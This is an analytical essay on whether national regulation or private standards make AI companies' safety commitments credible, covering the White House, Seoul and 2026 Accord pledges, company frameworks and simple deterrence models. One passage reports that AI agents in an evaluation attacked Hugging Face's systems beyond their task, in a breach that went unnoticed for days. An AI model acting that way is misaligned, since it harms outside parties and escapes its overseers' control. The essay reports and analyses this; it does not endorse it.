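# Whether National Regulation and Compliance Make AI Safety Commitments Credible

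## What a safety commitment is and what makes it credible

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something to reduce risk. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous capabilities before release, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, stop work when the risks grow too large. Most of these promises were voluntary at first, and a company that broke them faced no fine.

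A commitment is credible when outsiders have reason to expect that the company will keep it even when breaking it would benefit the company. People in AI policy disagree about whether voluntary promises can meet that test or whether a state first has to set rules and punish breaches. If voluntary promises are credible, legislators can leave much of the detail to the companies, which know the technology best. Otherwise, the public has less protection than the published documents suggest, and it may even be worse off than with no documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action at a company that has changed nothing.

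### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of promises to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Companies would have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find failures, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They would work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief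 could copy and run. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, build tools that mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model. The last two commitments were to prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not apply to slightly weaker models. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the administration changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The officials who obtained the promises regarded them as a stopgap. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues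 came into force, and the White House wrote in the same document that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, made a similar argument in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), saying that the promises were a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that three years after the commitments, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

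In May 2024, sixteen companies went further by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, stressed that the signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to assess the risks of its most capable models throughout their life, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If no mitigation could do that, "in the extreme" the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to be open about how they carried it out, except where openness would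 increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They remained free to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", but committed to publishing any changes and their reasons.

A safety framework is a company document that names the risks the company tests for, the thresholds that trigger action and the safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed the idea, identified nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and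 for the automation of AI research. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR found no condition for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four had signed the Seoul text, promising not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each risk category. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time, announcing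 in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached it for cybersecurity.

By then an accident had already strained the framework. From July 11 to 13, 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. In an independent investigation published the same month, METR counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation, about 700 of which joined the attack. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and began to rewrite the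 Preparedness Framework.

It is hard to tell from the 2023 and 2024 texts whether OpenAI broke a promise. The signatories promised to run tests, assess risks and set thresholds, but they did not promise that a test would never harm a bystander.

### Four conditions

A profit-seeking company's promise is credible to the extent that it is specific, outsiders can check it, the company would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, and the company cannot rewrite it at will.

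A commitment is specific if anyone could recognize a breach. Meta's commitment can be breached, because its framework says that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it is unclear what would count as a breach. Parts of the White House commitments are also vague. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect release decisions. A company could therefore test a model, find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment. To score the signatories' compliance, Wang and colleagues first had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because they could not tell from the text when a company had done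 enough.

Checking is harder, since most of what the companies promise happens out of sight. No one set up a mechanism to monitor the White House commitments. The Seoul text requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework, so a company can comply by explaining that it involves no outsiders. Anthropic has promised more disclosure than most, including regular Risk Reports on its models. But Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company as still evaluating itself, because it sets the goals, judges its progress toward them and in most cases decides alone what to redact. OpenAI went beyond self-reporting in November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards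 and monitoring from inside the company, under written rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This makes OpenAI's commitments meaningfully easier to check, though the assessors are there at the company's invitation.

The Hugging Face breach came to light partly because the victim had its own engineers and its own reasons to speak. Few breaches of a safety commitment have such a victim. A company that skips a test, or runs it half-heartedly, makes later harm more likely, but there is no injured party to notice the breach.

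Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, gave the classic account of the condition about rewriting. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a party can gain by giving up its own freedom of action. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its promise to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat and the enemy can see this. On this view, a commitment differs from a statement of intent because someone who has only resolved to do something can change his mind, and everyone who deals with him knows it.

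By that standard most safety frameworks are statements of intent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them dated between February and July 2026. Until February 2026 Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Williams and Freund found that even the first version had an escape clause, though it covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. Anthropic widened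 the clause in the second version so that it could lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

Revising a framework is not wrong in itself. The science of testing models is young, and companies still following a framework frozen in 2023 would by now be guarding against the wrong things. It would have been odd for OpenAI to leave its framework unchanged after the Hugging Face breach. Credibility depends on who has to agree to the change. Anthropic and OpenAI could each revise their rules without outside approval, and a promise that a company can change on its own gives the least assurance when keeping it starts to conflict with the company's interests.

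### What a breach has to cost

Gary Becker's "Crime and Punishment" (1968) is the usual starting point for thinking about the cost of a breach. Becker, also an economist, treated offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against the punishment they can expect, and the expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The same reasoning applies to a company and its promise. Let *G* be the company's gain from a breach, *F* the fine, *R* the loss of reputation when the breach comes out, and *p* the chance that it does come out. A company driven only by profit keeps the promise if

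*p*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*

Suppose that skipping a safeguard would gain a company $50 million (*G*), that exposure would cost it $10 million in reputation (*R*) and a $1 million fine (*F*), and that the chance of exposure is 0.2 (*p*). The expected cost of skipping the safeguard is 0.2 × ($10 million + $1 million), or $2.2 million, which is far less than the gain, so the company's promise to keep the safeguard is not credible. To make it credible through the fine alone, a regulator needs *F* = *G*/*p* − *R*, which is $250 million − $10 million = $240 million. If better inspection raises the chance of exposure to 0.8, a fine of $52.5 million is enough.

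| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Smallest fine that deters, with *G* = $50m and *R* = $10m |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $490m |
| 0.2 | $240m |
| 0.5 | $90m |
| 0.8 | $52.5m |
| 1.0 | $40m |

Openness alone would not make the promise in this example credible, because even if exposure were certain, the company would lose $11 million and gain $50 million by breaking it. Reputation alone would not be enough either, unless the company had far more of it at stake. With no fine and a one-in-five chance of exposure, *R* would have to be $250 million. Much of the disagreement between those who trust private standards (rules that companies or industry bodies write and apply without the force of law) and those who want public enforcement is about how large *R* is and who can raise *p*.

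The other three conditions affect the same calculation. A vague promise lowers *p*, because even a well-informed critic cannot establish that a breach took place. A company's control over its own tests also lowers *p*. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy had this defect, because reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. (OpenAI's decision to declare Astra Critical, with all the extra work that followed, is some evidence that a company can resist this incentive.) A company that is free to rewrite its promise can avoid a breach by amending the promise before it acts. It cannot be fined for breaking a rule it has withdrawn, so *R* shrinks to whatever trust it loses by making the change. Some observers did lose trust in Anthropic over version 3.0, so that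 amount is not zero, but no one has quantified it.

*G* deserves as much attention as the penalties. It consists of the money and time a company saves by breaking its commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power, which is a lot for a company whose main expense is computing. A company that stops to build safeguards while its competitors carry on may also lose its lead. *G* therefore rises when rivals cut corners, and a promise that was once credible may stop being credible even if its wording stays the same.

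The inequality treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the executive who approves a breach may have left before the company is fined. It leaves out motives other than profit, which are surely present in companies whose founders talk so often about catastrophe. It also assumes that the company can pay the fine. Becker saw that fines cost society little while detection uses real resources, which is a reason to set very large fines and inspect rarely. That may be good advice for small harms, but a fine large enough to deter a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and it would come only after the harm was done.

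### Credible and sufficient, and who has to believe

A company's safety commitment is credible to the extent that its actions match its words. Whether the commitment would reduce risk enough is a separate question, and one can improve while the other gets worse. A company may reliably keep a promise that is too weak to protect anyone.

Anthropic made its safety promises more believable by promising less. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include a promise to maintain or improve certain existing protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. This promise is easy to believe because the work is largely done. Security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing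 the model weights is now among the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone.

Williams and Freund think this was, on balance, the better course. They see three options Anthropic had: keep the pause commitment and fall behind by honoring it, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Using the clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They are right that candor has value, because a false sense of security can crowd out other protection. But they also note that Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny, and perhaps a regulator, if it had deployed a dangerous model in defiance of a pause commitment. If it publishes a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and deploys anyway, it will not provoke the same reaction, so lowering the promise has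 also lowered *R*.

How much credibility a promise needs depends on who is supposed to rely on it. The public bears the risk but has no contract with the companies and sees only what they choose to publish. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and that threat makes up a large part of *R*. But a chatbot is no worse a product for the bank that buys it when the developer skimps on testing for biological weapons risks, so customers' interests overlap only partly with the public's.

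Rival developers are a different audience for a safety commitment, because whether they believe it affects what they do. Anthropic has made some commitments that take effect only where it can be confident that other developers are doing the same, so they depend on other developers' commitments being credible. If every company waits this way, none will move first, even though all of them may prefer a safer industry. Anthropic gave this difficulty as its main reason for the rewrite. It writes that the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and that countries should harmonize their rules where this takes the form of national regulation.

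Other governments also have to be convinced, and they can see the least of what a company does. California can now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it cannot require this of a laboratory in Hangzhou. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese counterpart to the Western pledges, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, in which seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised safety assessments before release and testing throughout a model's life. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyberattack skills and for the ability to copy themselves. It has not published the results, so a foreign government deciding how far to restrain its own companies has only the report that the tests took place.

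## The case that safety promises need public enforcement

Some people want public enforcement of safety promises, meaning that a state authority with legal powers investigates and punishes breaches. They think voluntary promises have weaknesses that better drafting cannot fix, and that a promise can fail even if the company's founders were sincere. They argue that a company that keeps a burdensome promise falls behind rivals that don't. The company can also rewrite the promise once it becomes hard to keep, and outsiders see too little of its work to object in time.

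### Who asks for binding rules

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve of its model launches, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. In October 2026, after he had resigned and days after six companies had signed a 308-word voluntary accord at the White House, he said self-policing was "no substitute for hard law", according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, a Utah broadcaster. Robinson wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as in nuclear power, Chen reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). But he doesn't think a statute would be enough. He wrote in his resignation essay that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to Business Today's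 *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI rejected his account and said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, sent the leaders of Congress a letter asking for a federal AI law. The law would leave state AI laws in force and also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026) adds that they want specialists to oversee safety tests under uniform benchmarks, and the government to publish what it learns from each incident. They also want AI companies to have leaders who can make safer decisions "unburdened by profit maximization",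 according to the letter as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

Some of the companies agree with the attorneys general, who could cite a call by OpenAI's head of global affairs for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. That same month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the same access as an employee, and called on governments to make its rivals do the same. In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the law would require risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent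 tests with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further. A new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.

### A race between two companies

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) quantifies the competition argument with a model of two companies racing to dominate an AI market. Each round, the companies split 4 points of revenue in proportion to their speed. Following safety precautions costs a company 1 point a round, and skipping them makes it 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish a race of about 100 rounds wins a prize of 10,000 points, but a company that skips precautions risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has won.

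Suppose an unsafe company's risk of disaster is 50%. If both companies are safe, each expects 50 points a round from half the prize, plus 2 in revenue and minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An unsafe company facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds the time, which is worth 150 points a round, and earns 2.4 in revenue. The risk of disaster halves that total to 76.2, while the safe company gets 0.6. If both are unsafe, each expects 38.5. The table shows one company's payoff per round, first without a fine and then with a 40-point fine for skipping precautions.

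| The company's choice | Rival safe, no fine | Rival unsafe, no fine | Rival safe, fine of 40 | Rival unsafe, fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 | −1.5 |

Without a fine, skipping precautions gives each company a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and get 38.5 each, although they would get 51 each if both took precautions. This is an equilibrium because neither company can do better by changing course alone. Sincere public promises from both companies would not change the payoffs in the table. With the fine, taking precautions gives each company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both take them and neither pays the fine.

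A fine above 37.9 points is enough by itself to make a company better off taking precautions, whatever it expects its rival to do. Between 25.2 and 37.9, the company is better off taking them only if it expects its rival to do the same, so a believable promise from the rival can change its decision. A fine below 25.2 has no effect. If the regulator catches only one breach in five, the 37.9-point threshold rises to 189.5. Doubling the prize almost doubles the fine required, so a penalty that a legislature sets in dollars weakens as the market grows.

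If the fine applied to only one of the companies, that company would take precautions while its rival skipped them, and the payoff of the company taking precautions would fall from 38.5 to 0.6. A company in this position has good reason to want "actions taken by governments that bind everyone", as Amodei put it in an essay quoted by Lawfare, a site on law and security.

Amodei also thinks competition can make companies more responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this is equivalent to a reward for being safe, which would have to exceed 37.9 points a round to have the same effect as the fine. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, so the size of the real reward is unknown.

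The payoffs are invented, and Anthropic's recent conduct only partly fits them. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), though no law required this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The competition argument would predict Google's releases, but it would predict Anthropic's delay only if the company cares about more than its payoff or safety has a higher payoff than the game assumes.

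### When punishment does harm

Han and colleagues were more worried about too much punishment than too little. They built on their 2020 race model, in which companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on *s*, the speed of an unsafe company relative to a safe one. If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), companies end up taking precautions on their own. If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, they skip precautions and are collectively better off for it. Risks between these two thresholds form a dilemma zone, in which companies would all be better off taking precautions but end up skipping them. When *s* is 1.5, the zone runs from a risk of about 33% to about 78%.

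Only the dilemma zone needs a regulator. At lower risks, penalizing all unsafe development does harm. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe companies can expect 69.3 points each and two safe ones 51 each, so a fine that forced both to take precautions would lower each company's expected payoff by 18.3 points. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which it seldom does with a new technology.

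Han and colleagues propose a voluntary safety agreement between two companies that holds only if both join. If one joins and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing its development. Companies that refuse to join aren't punished, but they gain no easy advantage, because a company willing to commit will also skip precautions when it faces one that refuses. In the simulations, risk-taking won out at low risk and safety at high risk. In the dilemma zone, the option to commit generally reduced unsafe behavior compared with punishment alone. However, some companies that committed and then cheated survived when punishing them set the partner back and wasn't very effective.

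In the paper's model, the promises that work carry a penalty for breach. The White House and Seoul commitments carried none, so the result is less encouraging for voluntary promises than the paper's title suggests. The model also doesn't show that the state has to impose the penalty, since punishment by partners achieves much the same result. This works because partners in the model can see who has cheated, which real AI companies mostly can't.

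The warning about over-regulation depends on whose losses count. In the model, a disaster destroys the careless company's winnings and hurts nobody else, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can fall in the zone where precautions are a waste. Counting the public's losses too would shrink that zone, and might eliminate it for catastrophic risks. The warning is stronger for ordinary AI products whose failures hurt their makers more than anyone else.

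Han and colleagues suggest that companies could enforce their agreements through legal contracts. In the United States, such contracts could violate competition law. Another article in Lawfare explains that a court would hold a coordinated pause illegal per se, without weighing its benefits, if it regarded the pause as a restriction of output. The legal risk rises with how firmly a scheme binds its members, so making a scheme more credible also makes it legally riskier. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Even an agreement that companies police among themselves may therefore need help from the state.

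### Promises that come due later, in private

A company gives up least when it first signs a safety framework, because none of its models is near the thresholds yet. By the time a model reaches one, the company knows what the safeguards will cost and has customers waiting. It can then rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Commercial pressure on Anthropic may grow now that the public can buy its shares. Before its stock-market debut in November 2026, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

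A company can also keep the text of a commitment and change who applies it. Gulf News cites a report that in August 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models. OpenAI said that other teams had taken over the work. They may do it just as well, but no outsider had a say in the change. A legislature can weaken a statute too, but a company can't amend one by itself, and the revision argument depends only on that.

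Secrecy makes it easier for a company to retreat quietly from its safety promises. In September 2026 ten members of the House of Representatives wrote that they could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. During that time, outsiders could not have learned of the hack from the company's publications.

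Access that depends on goodwill can also end without notice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release if their developers submit them. Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, a first for a major model. Employees can also provide information, but relying on them is risky. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to KSL. OpenAI replied that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the firings give their former colleagues a reason to keep quiet.

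Secrecy also hinders regulators. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws a comparison with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. A regulator that could impose fines but not enter the building would catch few breaches, so its fines would deter little. The hidden-information argument therefore supports a right of inspection more directly than it supports penalties.

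### What the companies' requests prove

Amodei argues that voluntary standards are useful but insufficient, and that the law has to bring in the companies they don't reach. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he wrote that, because passing laws takes time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel. His essays therefore don't support reading the companies' calls for regulation as an admission that their promises are failing.

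A company may also ask for rules because it would profit from them. After Amodei's first essay, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, and warned that this could be "moat digging", a form of regulatory capture that builds barriers against newcomers. A limit on the pace of development that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is a recipe for the worst outcomes but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

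Self-interest doesn't discredit the request, though. In the game, each company earns 51 points with the fine and 38.5 without it, so a company that cared only about money would lobby for a fine on itself if its rival faced the same one. A company trying to protect itself from competition would lobby too, and the details of its proposal are a better guide than its motives. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Those would be odd requests from a company seeking a comfortable position. The speed limit fits that aim better, since a leader with a finished model loses less from a waiting period than a rival trying to catch up.

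Robinson and the attorneys general are more credible than the companies on whether safety promises are enough, because Robinson has left OpenAI and the attorneys general don't sell models. The attorneys general would, however, gain powers from the law they are asking for.

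## The case that private standards can hold without new regulation

People who would leave safety standards in private hands argue that self-interest already gives AI companies a strong reason to keep their public promises, because customers leave, staff resign and injured parties sue when a company breaks one. They think a new statute would add little to this incentive and would make the standards slower to change and less well informed. They still rely on existing law, including deception law, which lets an authority act against a company whose public statements mislead.

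The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made a similar argument in October 2026, when it welcomed a voluntary accord that six companies had signed at the White House. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives the arguments on both sides. He thinks voluntary commitments are a better start than critics allow but will probably have to become binding rules.

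### Speed and expertise

Legislators who regulate AI in advance have to guess at harms that few people have studied and require safeguards that engineers are still inventing, and their mistakes can last for decades. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to review the environmental effects of projects before approving them. The most thorough reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. Companies can correct a private standard much sooner. Anthropic, for example, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often than most legislatures could amend a statute.

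Private standards also cross borders more easily than laws do. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in a declaration on AI safety. The signatories say frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. No single parliament could have bound all ten companies. But Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments haven't signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the text.

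A company that is free to improve a standard quickly is also free to weaken it quickly. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

AI companies know more than regulators do about what their models can do and which safeguards work. The National Law Review, a legal news site, argues that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests would last longer. This is a good reason to let companies write the technical detail, but a much weaker reason to leave enforcement to them, since a state can punish a company for breaking a standard the company wrote itself.

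Wildeford sees voluntary standards as a stage that most safety regulation passes through. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these later became the basis of federal aviation rules. Trying a practice voluntarily lets an industry find out whether it works before a legislature makes it compulsory. On this account, private standards only have to hold for a while, which is more plausible than their holding indefinitely. But aviation had decades to move from voluntary practices to regulation, while Wildeford points out that AI often goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Other industries could also learn from their disasters. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. That might not be possible with AI, because a large enough disaster could leave no survivors.

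### Who already punishes a broken promise

Aalok Mehta, who led responsible AI policy at Google and now directs AI projects at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks customers give companies the strongest incentive. In WBOI's interview *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he said that people will be more comfortable using AI if they trust the product and the company behind it, and that polls in the United States and Europe show deep skepticism.

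That skepticism is mostly about AI in general, which complicates his argument. If one company's broken promise makes people distrust every chatbot, its rivals suffer much of the harm, and the company's own loss of reputation, *R* in the earlier inequality, is smaller than the damage to the industry. But rivals who could be hurt by a competitor's carelessness have a reason to police it, which is why American nuclear operators set up a private body to inspect one another after the Three Mile Island accident.

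Employees are better placed than customers to notice a breach. Mehta says that many of them worry about the risks themselves and work with models the public hasn't seen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 to air his concerns, and his post set off a wave of public warnings, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Within days, Amodei published his essay on slowing the development of new models. The timing doesn't prove that Coxon prompted the essay, but a resignation that gets this much attention hurts a company that depends on scarce researchers.

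Investors could punish a company too, since a scandal lowers the value of their shares. But they also reward speed. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, up more than 1,000%, according to a leaked filing cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. A company losing that much needs investors who expect growth, and they may punish a delay more readily than a skipped test. Insurers have a more direct interest in caution, because they pay for accidents and can demand safeguards before they sell a policy. But they are most useful for frequent losses, which they can price from past claims. There are no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay.

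Courts are perhaps the best-developed of these alternatives. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and judges often decide what is reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains that a voluntary commitment can therefore acquire legal force. Once enough companies follow a practice and experts endorse it, a company that neglects it risks losing a lawsuit if someone is hurt. The Cato Institute suggests that this could eventually extend the White House accord to companies that never signed it, though slowly, because it would require court cases. Cato also expects audit records to help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident.

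However, a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, and if the whole industry does so, the customary standard of care stays low. American courts have partly addressed this problem. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, though few tugs carried them at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. But a negligence claim still generally requires an injured party who can trace the harm to the company, and skipping a safety test seldom causes harm that someone can trace in this way.

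### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump prefers that name. The one-page text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, describes four layers of controls and audits, each of which leaves important questions open.

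| Layer | What each company "should" do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack other systems | What makes controls "robust", and how much risk is too much |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
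| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, who chooses the auditor, and who sees the results |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

The Cato Institute writes that the companies "must" take these steps, but the companies wrote only that "we believe each company should implement the following four layers of controls and audits". Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He says any government lawyer would have struck out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way.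 He finds "will" only where the companies say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

Martin's reading is a little too harsh. Near the end, the signatories say they believe the controls and audits are critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Anyone accusing a signatory of breaking its word could cite that sentence.

It would still be hard to prove the accusation. The Accord has no deadlines, so a company without an external auditor a year later could say it was still looking for one. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so weak controls that worked as designed could pass. Nautilus reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their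 own terms. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the same criticism of the scope and scale of oversight. The Accord also does not name a level of risk at which a company would stop, whereas under the Seoul commitments companies were at least supposed to set one for themselves.

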